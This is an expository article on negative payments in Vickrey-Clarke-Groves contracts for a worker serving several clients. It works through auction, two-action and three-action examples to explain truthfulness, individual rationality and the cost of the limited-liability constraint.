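# Negative payments in VCG contracts and the limited-liability constraint

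## Principals, agents and the VCG payment rule

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) contract is a rule for paying one worker who serves several clients, when the clients cannot watch him work and each client alone knows what the result is worth to her. It combines contract theory, in which pay depends on results, with a payment rule from auction theory that gives people no reason to lie about what they want. Under a VCG contract, the clients report their values honestly and the worker chooses the action that is best for everyone together, counting his own effort as a cost. But the contract sometimes requires the worker to pay his clients, which limited liability, a standard condition on contracts, forbids.

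### A freelancer and his clients

Suppose that three shop owners hire a freelance programmer to build a booking system they will all use. Economists call the owners the principals and the programmer the agent. By custom, a principal is "she" and the agent is "he". The agent chooses an action, here how carefully to test the software, and he alone spends the time and effort it takes. The owners see only the outcome, which is whether the system runs or crashes on opening day. They cannot be sure from the outcome how carefully he tested, because a well-tested system can still crash and a poorly tested one can run. Economists call this a hidden action. Because of it, the owners cannot usefully promise to pay for forty hours of testing and can only base payment on the outcome. In its simplest form, a contract is a list of payments, one for each possible outcome.

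The list needs some care, as an example with a single principal shows. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a case in which the outcome can be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. If the agent idles, the outcome is worth 0. With moderate effort, it is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. With full effort, it is worth 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. Suppose the principal promises to pay the agent 0, 1 or 3 for these outcomes, respectively.

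| Action | Agent's cost | Principal's expected value | Expected value minus cost | Expected pay | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Full effort | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2⅔ | ⅔ |

The fourth column shows welfare, which is the expected value of an action to the principals minus its cost to the agent. Payments cancel out because the agent receives whatever a principal pays. Full effort has the highest welfare, but the agent compares the figures in the last column and chooses moderate effort. If the principal instead pays nothing for the two lower outcomes and 3 for the best one, the agent gains ½ from either moderate or full effort. Contract theorists usually assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favor, so he now chooses full effort. The principal keeps 3.5 on average, up from 2, and the new contract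 pays no more than the old one for any outcome.

With three shop owners, the agent considers the sum of their payments, and welfare counts the sum of their values. The owners do not know what the agent did, and there is now a second information problem, because each owner alone knows what a working system is worth to her. One owner may take two hundred bookings a week and another may take five.

### Asking the principals what they want

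Finding the action with the highest welfare requires asking the principals for their values. So in a VCG contract, each principal first reports what every outcome is worth to her, and the payments then depend on everyone's reports as well as the outcome.

A designer wants the contract to be truthful, meaning that each principal does best by reporting her real values, whatever the others report. The contract should also satisfy individual rationality (IR), meaning that a principal who reports truthfully does not lose on average by taking part, though she may lose in some outcomes.

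A simple contract, called "first-price", has each principal pay the value she reported for whichever outcome occurs. This can lead the agent to choose a job with much lower welfare than the best one. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, shown here with ten principals. The agent can do job A at no cost, job B at a cost of 0.1 or job C at a cost of 0.5, and each job is certain to succeed. Eight principals value only job A, at 1 each. One values only B, at 1.1, and one values only C, at 1.5. Job A therefore has a welfare of 8, while B and C have a welfare of 1 each. Suppose the eight offer nothing and the other two offer their full values. The agent then earns 1 after costs from either B or C, and he does C. None of the eight can gain by changing her offer alone, because she would have to offer more than 1 to make the agent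 switch, and job A is worth only 1 to her. All eight would gain if each offered a little.

As the number of principals grows, the welfare of such an outcome falls towards zero as a share of the best available. Welfare is also lost in another case with only one principal, who understates her values because she benefits from doing so. As the number of possible actions grows, the welfare she and the agent reach falls to about half of what was possible.

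### The rule in an auction

Auction theorists had met the same problem earlier and solved it. Three people bid for a painting that they value at 10, 7 and 4. If the winner pays her own bid, she will bid less than her value, and if she bids too low, the painting goes to someone who values it less. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay the second-highest bid, which is 7 if the others bid their values. Her own bid then affects only whether she wins. Bidding 8 instead of 10 leaves the price at 7, and bidding 6 loses her a painting she could have bought for 3 less than she values it. The bidder who values it at 7 could win by bidding 11, but she would then pay 10.

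The winner's payment of 7 also equals the loss her presence causes the others, because without her the next bidder would have had the painting and enjoyed a value of 7. In this form, the rule extends to cases with no "second price" at all, such as online advertising. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, describe how each advertiser pays the cost that her presence imposes on the rest, measured by their own bids. Google introduced an auction close to this design for some of its advertisements in late 2012.

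Suppose a page has two ad slots, one drawing 100 clicks and the other 60, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 3 and 1. The highest bidder gets the better slot.

- With the top advertiser present, the others get 3 × 60 = 180.
- Without her they would move up, and get 3 × 100 + 1 × 60 = 360.
- She therefore pays 180 for clicks worth 500 to her, and gains 320.

If she understates her value as 2, she drops to the lower slot. The others then get 300 instead of the 360 they would get without her, so she pays only 60. But her clicks are now worth 300 to her, so her gain falls to 240.

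Why does this work in general? Write each person's payment as

*payment = constant term − the others' reported value from the decision.*

The constant term is any amount that depends only on what the others report. The person's gain is her value from the decision minus her payment, which comes to

*gain = her own value + the others' reported value − constant term.*

The bidder cannot change the constant term in her payoff. The rest is the total value of the decision, and the auctioneer already chooses the decision with the highest reported total. If she reports her real values, he therefore maximises the same sum she wants maximised. A false report either changes nothing or leads him to a decision that is worse for her. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so telling the truth is always her best choice.

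The rule gives the auction payments when an agent's constant term equals the highest total value the others could reach without her. She then pays the loss she causes them. Her gain is the best total with her minus the best total without her. This cannot be negative when no decision harms her, so the rule also satisfies individual rationality.

Clarke and Groves arrived at the general rule by working on different problems. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, sought a way to fund goods that everyone shares, where each citizen has a reason to understate her demand and let others pay. In his scheme, part of each person's contribution is a fixed charge that her own report cannot change. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered the head of a conglomerate who relies on reports from its unit managers, and found pay rules under which the managers report accurately and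 decide well.

The constant term does not affect anyone's incentives, but it determines how much money changes hands. Before turning to his auction, Vickrey examined a scheme of the same family for a public agency that buys a commodity from sellers and resells it to buyers. The scheme gave both sides an incentive to report truthfully, but the agency paid out more than it took in, and he doubted that anyone could justify the cost. Clarke's contributions always cover the cost of supply and usually exceed it. Both designs induce truthful reporting, and much of the later debate about VCG contracts concerns how freely the constant term can be set.

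### From bidders to principals

The VCG rule carries over to contracts with the principals as bidders and the agent as auctioneer. The principals report what they want, and the agent makes the decision that affects them all. Each principal's expected payment again equals a constant term minus the others' welfare, which now accounts for the agent's cost. A VCG contract is a truthful contract under which the agent always chooses the action with the highest reported welfare. The auction-inspired VCG contract copies the auction exactly, so each principal's expected payment is the loss her presence causes the other parties.

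An auctioneer follows the rules of the auction, but the agent in a contract follows his own interest, and nobody sees whether he worked. The payments must therefore keep the principals honest and, spread over the possible outcomes, also make the best action worthwhile for the agent. Money should flow to the agent, as it flows to the auctioneer in an auction, but it is difficult to say when it flows from the agent to the principals instead.

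### How the idea developed

The setting predates the payment rule. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) gave that name to cases where several principals try to influence one agent whose action they cannot observe. Some of these cases arise by choice, as when many manufacturers sell through the same broker. According to the 1972 census that the paper cites, over $85 billion of the $695 billion of American wholesale trade passed through such agents and brokers. Other cases arise from the agent's position, as when a brand manager answers to both the marketing and the finance director, or a firm pays tax to both the state and the federal government.

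In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals set their payment schedules separately. Together, the schedules induce whatever action the agent takes at the lowest total payment. That action is fully efficient only if the principals, acting together, could induce the action they would want from an observable agent at no extra cost. When hidden action would already hurt a united group of principals, a divided group generally does worse still. The model has no private values, so the principals do not have to be induced to reveal anything. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, their companion paper of the same year, gives a more favorable result for first-price offers under complete information. An efficient action always results in the equilibria they thought most plausible.

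*Principal-agent VCG contracts* (Lavi and Shamash, 2022), first announced in a 2019 abstract, applies the VCG rule to contracts by letting the payments to an agent depend on the offers of all the principals. The model allows several agents, whose actions are observable. An efficient equilibrium exists in strictly more cases under these contracts than under ordinary ones, but the greatest possible loss of welfare in equilibrium is the same for both.

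Ron Lavi and Elisheva Shamash then joined Tal Alon and Inbal Talgam-Cohen to bring hidden action back into the model, now combined with private values. Their paper appeared in *Operations Research* in January 2024. They proved that every common agency setting has a VCG contract. They also proved that, when the possible values form a convex set (any average of two possible valuations is also possible), every truthful contract that leads the agent to the best action has expected payments that follow the formula above. A designer who wants both truthfulness and the best action can therefore adjust only the constant terms and the spread of payments over outcomes. Alon and colleagues also found settings in which no such contract satisfies both individual rationality and limited liability.

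### The two-action example

The difficulty appears even with one principal and one agent, who has a project and can work on it or idle. Alon and colleagues use a case of this form in their proof.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The principal values success at 3 and failure at 0. She sees whether the project succeeded, but not what the agent did. The project always succeeds if he works and succeeds half the time if he is idle, so a failure proves that he was idle, while a success is much weaker evidence that he worked. The probabilities and costs are public knowledge. Only the principal knows her values, and she may report any other pair of non-negative numbers if she expects to gain by it, so a payment rule has to work for every pair she could have.

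## Computing the payments and seeing which are negative

In the auction-inspired VCG contract, a principal's payment for each outcome combines three numbers:

*payment = best welfare without her − best welfare with her + her reported value for the outcome that occurred.*

The best welfare with her is the highest reported welfare that any action can reach. To find the best welfare without her, the designer removes her values, keeps everyone else's and finds the best action again, which may be different. The designer can compute both figures once the reports are in, before the agent starts. Only her reported value varies with the outcome.

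Call the difference between the two welfare figures her contribution, since it is the amount by which her presence raises the best welfare. The formula then becomes shorter:

*payment = her reported value for the outcome − her contribution.*

On average, a principal's payment equals the loss she causes the other parties, because her own value cancels out. That loss is the best welfare the others could have had without her, minus the welfare they have with her. The others include the agent, so a principal whose preferences make him work harder pays for the extra work.

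### Why the agent and the principals cooperate

The agent's total pay after an outcome is the sum of the reported values for that outcome minus the sum of the contributions. He cannot change the contributions, because they depend only on the reports. So for any action,

*his average gain = the action's reported welfare − the sum of the contributions.*

He therefore picks the action with the highest reported welfare, out of self-interest and without anyone watching.

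For a principal, real average value minus average payment works out as

*her average gain = welfare of the chosen action, counted with her real values − best welfare without her.*

The argument from the auction then applies, with the agent in place of the auctioneer. A principal cannot change the last term, and if she reports truthfully, the agent maximises the first, so the contract is truthful.

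A truthful principal's value minus her payment equals her contribution in every outcome. Her contribution cannot be negative as long as she values no outcome below zero, so the contract is also individually rational. It goes further than individual rationality requires, because her gain is the same in every outcome and the agent bears all the risk.

### One principal

In the two-action example, suppose that the principal reports her real values, 3 for success and 0 for failure.

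- Idling has a welfare of ½ × 3 − 0 = 1.5.
- Working has a welfare of 3 − 1 = 2, so the best welfare with her is 2.
- Without her, nobody values success. The agent should idle, and the best welfare is 0.

| Outcome | Best welfare without her | Best welfare with her | Her reported value | Payment to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Failure | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The agent receives 1 on success and pays 2 on failure. If he works, he always succeeds and gains 1 − 1 = 0. If he idles, he gets ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 on average, so he works. The principal keeps 3 − 1 = 2 after a success and would receive 2 from the agent after a failure.

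Misreporting does not help the principal. If she reports that success is worth only 1, idling has the higher reported welfare, at 0.5 against 0, and the payments become 0.5 on success and −0.5 on failure. The agent idles, the payments average zero, and she gets 1.5 on average instead of 2. If she reports 10, the agent still works and she still pays 1 on success. The charge for failure rises from 2 to 9, but he never fails when he works.

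With the low report, the formula also produces a negative payment that isn't needed. When success really is worth only 1 to the principal, the agent should idle, which he would do for no pay. The contract still pays him 0.5 on success and charges him 0.5 on failure. A designer could set both payments to zero without changing anyone's average gain or choice. The negative payment in the original example is harder to remove.

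### Selling the project to the agent

The payments of 1 and −2 are what the agent would get if the principal sold him the project for 2. He would keep the project's yield, which is 3 on success and 0 on failure, so after paying the price he would have 1 on success and −2 on failure.

The sale solves the hidden-action problem. Idling saves the agent 1 but lowers the probability of getting 3 by 0.5, an expected loss of 1.5. Under an ordinary wage, the principal bears that loss, so the agent gains by idling even though it destroys value. After the sale, the agent bears the loss himself, so he does better by working. The principal does not need to know what he did, since her income no longer depends on it.

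Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average gain. *Buying Opinions* (2022), a paper about paying someone to gather information, describes the standard recipe. The principal first gives the agent a payoff identical to her own, so that he faces her decision problem. She then lowers every payment by the same amount until he does only as well as he would elsewhere. The auction-inspired contract with one principal follows this recipe, and the amount she subtracts is her contribution.

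The sale works only if the agent stays bound by it. In the setting of *Buying Opinions*, he can leave after learning something, so the principal generally cannot get the ideal result at the ideal cost by selling. The two-action example also depends on the agent being bound. If he could idle, see the project fail and leave without paying the 2, idling would give him ½ on average and working would give him 0.

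### Why the failure payment falls below zero

Working costs the agent 1 more than idling and raises the chance of success by one half. He will work only if half the difference between the success and failure payments covers that cost, so the success payment must be at least 2 higher than the failure payment. His average pay for working is 1, the loss the principal causes by having him work. Since work always succeeds, the success payment must be 1, so the failure payment must be at most −1.

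The auction-inspired contract pays the agent −2 on failure because its payments differ by 3, the gap between the principal's own values for the two outcomes. That is a larger gap than the agent needs. If the contract paid 1 on success and −1 on failure, he would be indifferent between working and not working, and by the usual convention he would work. But any contract with the same average pay must charge him for failure to get him to work.

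Negative payments also appear in other models. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) treats the contract as a statistical test of effort, in which the principal observes how a system moves over time and pays one of two amounts. Unless the model rules out negative payments, the payment after a result that suggests low effort is generally negative.

By the short formula for the auction-inspired contract, a principal's payment is negative in exactly those outcomes that she values at less than her contribution. So if she values an outcome at 0, she receives money in that outcome whenever her presence raises welfare. A designer can check this from the reports without working out the agent's incentives.

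In the two-action example, the agent can avoid the charge by working. In the three-action example from the survey by Dütting and colleagues, he can be charged even after full effort, which is the best action. Full effort has a welfare of 4, so the principal's contribution is 4, and the payments for the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to her are −4, −3 and 3. With full effort, the agent receives 3 five times in six. One time in six, through bad luck alone, he pays 3 and ends up 5 worse off, counting the cost of his effort. His average pay of 2 just covers that cost, while moderate effort would lose him 1 on average and idling would lose him 4. The principal keeps 4 whatever happens, compared with an average of 3.5 under her best contract without negative payments.

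### A second principal

If a second principal also values success at 3 and failure at 0, the two together value success at 6, so welfare is 6 − 1 = 5 when the agent works and 3 when it idles. Removing either principal leaves the single-principal example, where the best welfare was 2, so each principal's contribution is 5 − 2 = 3.

- On success, each pays 3 − 3 = 0.
- On failure, each pays 0 − 3 = −3, so the agent owes them 6 in total.

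If the agent works, he succeeds and receives nothing, so he loses the 1 he spent on the work. If he idles, he pays 6 half the time and loses 3 on average. Working is his better choice, but it leaves him 1 worse off than not signing.

An owner of the project could make 5 from it after subtracting the cost of his effort. The two principals each end up with 3, so the contract is like a sale in which the agent pays a total of 6 for a project worth 5.

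This would not happen if everyone knew the principals' values. Bernheim and Whinston proved that when the agent is risk-neutral and payments can have either sign, principals who set their payments separately can still reach the ideal action at the ideal cost. In such an equilibrium, the agent is as well off as if he had refused, and in this example the principals would share 5. In the VCG contract, the payments must also give the principals a reason to report their values truthfully, so each gets the full amount by which her presence raises welfare, and those amounts overlap.

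The overlap arises because neither principal is pivotal, meaning that neither one's report changes the decision. Working instead of idling is worth 1.5 on average to each principal and costs the agent 1, so either principal's value alone would justify the work. Neither causes a loss to anyone, so on average neither pays, and nobody covers the agent's cost.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, illustrate the rule with a community of five that must decide on a joint project. In one case, the project hurts one member by 5 and benefits each of the others by 2. The total is 3, so the community goes ahead. If any one supporter were removed, the total would still be positive, at 1, so the supporters pay nothing. The member who loses 5 gets no compensation. In another case, the project hurts one member by 7 and the others gain 1, 1, 3 and 4, for a total of 2. Without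 the member who gains 3, the total would be −1, so she pays 1. Without the member who gains 4, it would be −2, so she pays 2. The two who gain 1 each pay nothing.

The payments can fall short even when every principal is pivotal. Nisan's textbook chapter, *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, considers a government that builds a bridge if the citizens' total value exceeds its cost. A pivotal citizen pays the cost minus the others' total value, which equals her own value minus the surplus (the total value minus the cost). If two citizens are pivotal, each of them deducts the full surplus, so the government collects too little. With two or more citizens who value the bridge, the payments cover the cost only if the total value equals it.

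In the two-action example, this happens if each principal values success at 1.5. Work is then worth 0.75 on average to each principal and 1.5 to both, and it costs the agent 1. Both principals are pivotal, since 0.75 alone would not justify the work. The surplus is 0.5, so each pays 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the agent receives 0.5 for work that costs him 1. In the bridge case, the government can cover the shortfall from taxes, but in a VCG contract the agent bears it himself.

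### A loss in one outcome and a loss on average

| Principals | Total pay on success | Total pay on failure | Agent's average gain if he works | Agent's average gain if he idles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, valuing success at 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two, valuing success at 1.5 each | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Two, valuing success at 3 each | 0 | −6 | −1 | −3 |

All three contracts contain a negative payment, but they affect the agent differently. With one principal, he breaks even by working, and the only problem is that he must pay if the project fails. A risk-neutral agent who had the money and could not run away would be willing to sign. An agent with no savings could not credibly promise to pay, although an advance deposit might solve that if he could raise it.

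With two principals, the agent loses money on average when he takes the action the contract is meant to induce, so even a rich agent would refuse it. Spreading the payments differently over the outcomes would not help, because the average payment would stay the same. A deposit would not help either, since it would only make him lose the money earlier.

A designer can test separately for an average loss. The agent's average gain is the best welfare minus the sum of the principals' contributions, so he loses on average whenever the contributions add up to more than the best welfare. With one principal, her contribution always equals the best welfare, because there is nothing to gain without her. In an example with two principals who both want success, the contributions add up to 6 and the best welfare is 5, so the agent loses 1 on average.

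When principals want different things, they compete for the agent, and he can be well paid. Suppose he can do one of two jobs at a cost of 1 each, or do nothing, and each job is certain to succeed. The first principal values only job X, at 5, and the second values only job Y, at 4. Job X has the highest welfare, 4. Without the first principal, the best welfare would be 3, and without the second it would still be 4, so their contributions are 1 and 0. The first principal pays 5 − 1 = 4 for job X, the second pays nothing, and the agent gains 3. The first principal's payment is −1 if the agent does job Y or nothing, so the contract contains negative payments, but the agent never has to make them.

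Alon and colleagues used the case in which nobody is pivotal to show that the auction-inspired contract can violate limited liability. Suppose that no principal's presence causes the others any loss, and that the best action costs the agent something. Every principal's average payment is then zero. If payments can't be negative, they must all be zero in every outcome that the best action can produce, so the agent earns nothing from that action and still bears its cost. Idling is free and can't lose him money, so he will idle, which contradicts the requirement that he choose the action with the highest welfare.

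In the example with two principals who value success at 3 each, if the designer replaces the two failure payments of −3 with zeros, the agent gets nothing whether the project succeeds or fails, so he has no reason to work. Raising the success payments would give him a reason, but the principals would then pay more than the loss they cause. Charging them more than that loss means changing the constant term, which other VCG contracts do, though this sometimes violates individual rationality.

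## Writing down the limited-liability constraint

Limited liability (LL) means that no payment to the agent is negative in any outcome. When several principals share the agent, each principal's payment must be at least zero for every set of reports and every outcome. The auction-inspired contract in the two-action example violates LL because the agent owes 2 after a failure.

The agent never has to pay that 2 if he works, but the limited-liability constraint still applies to it. If the constraint covered only the outcomes that the intended action can produce, a designer could set the charge for failure at a million. Such a charge influences the agent only if he would have to pay it, so his ability to pay matters.

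Dütting and colleagues point out that the constraint also ensures that an agent with a zero-cost action, such as idling, does not lose on average by signing the contract. Because payments are never negative, idling leaves him with zero or more, and he will choose another action only if he expects it to be at least as good.

### Where to set the floor

A floor of zero suits an agent with no money. If he has savings, the designer can let the payments fall as low as minus the amount he owns. In the two-action example, the agent works only if the success payment is at least 2 higher than the failure payment, and he signs only if his average pay covers his cost of 1. The cheapest contracts that meet both conditions are these:

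| Agent's savings | Payment on failure | Payment on success | Agent's average gain | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 or more | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each unit that the agent can put at risk reduces what the principal pays by one unit, until the agent's pay just covers his cost. The auction-inspired contract has a wider gap between its payments, so it requires the agent to have savings of 2.

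With several principals, the designer must also decide whether the floor applies to each principal's payment or only to the sum of the payments. In the earlier example with two jobs, if the agent does job Y, the second principal pays him 4 and the first principal's payment is −1. The sum is 3, so he can pay the first principal out of the second's money. A floor on the sum allows this, but a floor on each payment does not. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) uses the floor on the sum for this reason.

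Alon and colleagues note that their results hold under either version of the constraint. Suppose the total payment is never negative and each principal pays at least zero on average. The designer can then split the total for every outcome in proportion to the principals' average payments. No share is negative, and each principal's average payment stays the same. The agent's incentives also stay the same because the agent cares only about the total.

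A floor on the average payment is much weaker than a floor on the payment in every outcome. The contract that pays 1 on success and −2 on failure meets the average floor, since the agent earns 1 on average by working. The contract with two principals who each value success at 3 also meets it, but its average payment is 0, which does not cover the agent's cost. A designer who wants only to prevent average losses should therefore require the average payment to cover the agent's cost, which is individual rationality for the agent.

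The floor can also apply to pay minus cost. In the three-action example, where the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal, the contract that pays (0, 0, 3) for these outcomes never pays the agent less than zero. But an agent who makes full effort and gets the middle outcome receives nothing, so his pay minus cost is −2.

To keep the agent's profit from ever falling below zero, the principal would have to pay at least 2 for either outcome that full effort can produce. To induce full effort, she must also pay 3 more for the best outcome than for the middle one, because full effort costs the agent 1 more than moderate effort and raises the chance of the best outcome by only a third. The payments are then 2 for the middle outcome and 5 for the best, and she keeps 1.5 on average. She does better to pay 1 for either outcome and accept moderate effort, which leaves her 3 and the agent with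 zero profit. Welfare then drops from 4 to 3. This stricter floor makes sense when the agent has to spend money, for example on materials, and less sense when his cost is time or effort.

A cap on payments protects the principal in the same way. *The Risk-Sharing problem under limited liability constraints in a single-period model* (Martin, 2020) treats both limits together. In a standard model with normally distributed noise, the ideal wage rises linearly with output, so an agent who does exactly what he agreed to can still owe money, and the principal can owe him more than he produced. Martin likens a floor combined with a cap to the pay bands that many organisations use.

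A cap on payments can make an action impossible to induce. In the three-action example, full effort requires a gap of 3 between the two top payments, so no contract with payments between 0 and 2.5 can induce it. The auction-inspired contract always satisfies one natural cap, since no principal pays more than the value she reported for the outcome.

### Sappington and Innes

According to Martin, Holmström put bounds on wages in the 1970s as part of a proof that an optimal contract exists. Sappington's *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent* (1983) studied the limit itself. In its model, the principal and the agent sign a contract when both know only how likely each level of the agent's productivity is. Then the agent alone learns his productivity and chooses how much to produce. Selling him the project would be ideal for the principal, but an agent who learns after buying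 that his productivity is low will want to walk away.

Sappington gives an example in which the agent's productivity *θ* is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and producing an output worth *x* costs him (*x*/*θ*)². The efficient output is ½ when *θ* is 1 and 2 when *θ* is 2, and the average surplus is 5/8. If the agent buys the project for 5/8, he gains 3/8 when *θ* is 2 and loses 3/8 when *θ* is 1.

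Suppose the agent may leave without penalty once he knows his productivity. To get the efficient outputs, the principal must pay ¼ for an output of ½, which just covers the unproductive agent's cost. A productive agent could produce that same output at a cost of 1/16 and keep 3/16. To make him produce 2 instead, which costs him 1, she must pay 1 + 3/16 = 19/16.

She can do better by asking less of the unproductive agent. If she lowers his output to 2/7 and pays 4/49 for it, the productive agent gains less by pretending to be unproductive, so she can pay only 52/49 for the output of 2. Her average profit rises from about 0.53 to 0.57, still below the 0.625 she would get from a sale. Sappington proved that, in general, the principal gives up efficiency in every state except the most productive one and perhaps some very unproductive ones.

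In 1990, Innes connected limited liability to debt in an article in the same journal, the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Under a debt contract, the agent owes a fixed sum out of what the project yields, keeps the rest, and owes nothing more if the yield falls short. In the three-action example, a debt of 4 gives the payments (0, 0, 3), which are the payments from selling the project for 4 with the negative ones replaced by zero.

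Raising negative payments to zero can remove the agent's incentive to work. In the two-action example, the sale's payments of 1 and −2 become 1 and 0, and the agent then gains ½ by idling and nothing by working. The debt has to be smaller than the sale price. A debt of 1, for example, leaves him 2 on success, which is enough to make him work.

Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, credits Innes with another condition that many later models adopted, that pay should never fall as the outcome improves. Otherwise, the agent gains by hiding or spoiling part of his output.

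*The form of incentive contracts* (2012) shows that the best contract for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability depends on how much the principal gets back from rewarding effort in each possible state of the world. Debt is best if that return is higher in better states, and a bonus with a cap is best if it is lower.

### Why designers impose it

The simplest reason for the constraint is that many agents have no money to pay, and the law often excuses them from paying. Sappington lists bankruptcy clauses, terms that permit breach of contract, and company charters that limit a shareholder's loss to the value of her shares. Society may also want to encourage some risky activities, or to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

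Alon and colleagues justify the constraint by arguing that principals can bear more risk than agents, since they usually have more money and can absorb a loss. A manager does not normally pay the shareholders when he loses their investment, and a freelancer does not buy projects from his clients. Other economists, including Bernheim and Whinston, model this difference by assuming that the agent dislikes risk. Limited liability lets a designer keep the simpler assumption that everyone cares only about their average payoff.

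Without either assumption, the optimal contracts in theory are ones that are not used in practice. The mildest example is selling the project to the agent. In a more extreme example, Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that a seller who does not know the buyers' values can often take their entire gain from an auction by exploiting any correlation between those values.

*Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) gives the payments for two bidders, each with a high or low value. Suppose the values are 20 and 10, equally likely, and let *p* be the probability that the two bidders' values match. The table shows what a low-value bidder pays the seller. A negative number means the seller pays her.

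| *p* | Payment if the rival's value is also low | Payment if the rival's value is high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.51 | −55 | 62.5 |
| 0.501 | −617.5 | 625 |

When the rival's value is high, the low-value bidder does not get the object, yet at *p* = 0.501 she pays 625. She accepts because she breaks even on average. As the correlation disappears, both the payments she makes and the payments she receives grow without limit. Crémer and McLean themselves thought the result conflicted with economic intuition and informal evidence.

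A limit on what people can lose rules out such contracts, and the seller can no longer take all the gain. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information Under Limited Liability* studies a principal who sees a signal correlated with the agent's private information. Whenever the limit binds, the agent keeps some of the gain and the principal cannot reach the ideal result. If the limit is a floor on payments, it binds only when the signal responds too weakly to the agent's information, which is also when the Crémer-McLean payments become extreme.

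### The minimum payment and the agent's rent

Once the floor is zero, a designer needs to know the least it costs to induce each action. Dütting and colleagues set this out as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let *q*(*i*, *j*) be the probability of outcome *j* under action *i*, let *c*(*i*) be the cost of that action, and let *t*(*j*) be the payment for outcome *j*. To induce action *i*, the designer chooses the payments to

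*minimise Σⱼ q(i, j) t(j)*

subject to

*Σⱼ q(i, j) t(j) − c(i) ≥ Σⱼ q(k, j) t(j) − c(k) for every other action k,*

*t(j) ≥ 0 for every outcome j.*

The first line is the average pay for the action. The second requires the action to be at least as good for the agent as any other, and the third is limited liability. The solution gives the minimum average pay for that action.

In the two-action example, the solution is the contract for an agent without savings. It pays 2 on success and 0 on failure, so the minimum payment for work that costs 1 is 2.

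The other 1 is the agent's rent, his average earnings above the cost of his action. He earns it because an idle agent also succeeds half the time, so a payment of 2 for success is worth 1 to him even if he does nothing. He will work only if working leaves him with at least 1 after his cost.

The general formula for two actions and two outcomes shows what drives the rent. If work succeeds with probability *p*, idling succeeds with probability *r*, and work costs *c*, then

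*minimum payment = pc / (p − r) and rent = rc / (p − r).*

The rent is high when success is weak evidence that the agent worked. If an idle agent never succeeds, the rent is zero and limited liability costs the principal nothing. If an idle agent succeeds nine times in ten and a working agent always succeeds, the principal must pay 10 for success to induce work that costs the agent 1, and 9 of that is rent.

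Without the floor, the cheapest payments in the two-action example are 1 and −1. The floor raises both by 1, which is the rent. This holds generally for a risk-neutral agent. Adding the same amount to every payment does not change which action he prefers, so the designer can always raise the payments enough to meet the floor. If payments have no cap, limited liability can therefore make an action more expensive to induce, but never impossible. Some actions are impossible to induce with or without the floor, because the agent could mix other actions to produce the same chances of each outcome at a lower average cost.

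The extra expense can change which action the principal prefers. She keeps 1 if she pays 2 for work, but 1.5 if she pays nothing and lets the agent idle. Alon and colleagues note that in an example of this kind she prefers to pay nothing, although work has the higher welfare. A VCG contract must still induce work, so the principal would have to pay 2, twice the average payment in the auction-inspired contract.

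### The three-action example

The same calculation for the example from Dütting and colleagues gives a minimum payment for each action.

| Action | Cost | Principal's expected value | Minimum payment | Agent's rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Full effort | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The principal chooses full effort and pays (0, 0, 3). She pays only for the best outcome because it is the strongest evidence of full effort. It is 5/3 times as likely under full effort as under moderate effort, while the middle outcome is only a third as likely. Any payment for the middle outcome would reward moderate effort more than full effort, so she would have to raise the top payment to compensate.

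The agent's rent of 0.5 equals what he could earn from moderate effort under the same contract, which is half of 3, or 1.5, minus the cost of 1. The principal can induce moderate effort without leaving him a rent, because his only tempting alternative is idling, which never produces an outcome for which he is paid.

Without the floor, the principal can earn 4 by selling the project, with payments of (−4, −3, 3). She can also earn 4 by subtracting the rent from every payment in the contract with the floor, which gives (−0.5, −0.5, 2.5). Under this second contract, the agent breaks even with full effort and needs savings of 0.5, compared with 4 for the sale.

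In this example, limited liability lowers the principal's payoff by 0.5 but leaves total surplus unchanged, because the agent still takes the best action and receives the 0.5 that the principal loses. In the two-action example, the principal's payoff also falls by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, but the agent idles and earns nothing, so total surplus falls by 0.5 as well.

### How much the constraint can cost

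The worst-case loss is much larger. *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* compares the best possible welfare with the welfare that results when a principal picks the contract that is best for her under limited liability. If better outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher effort, the largest possible ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels. With two levels, up to half the welfare can be lost, and with ten levels, up to nine tenths. In the two-action example, the ratio is 2 to 1.5, so a quarter is lost.

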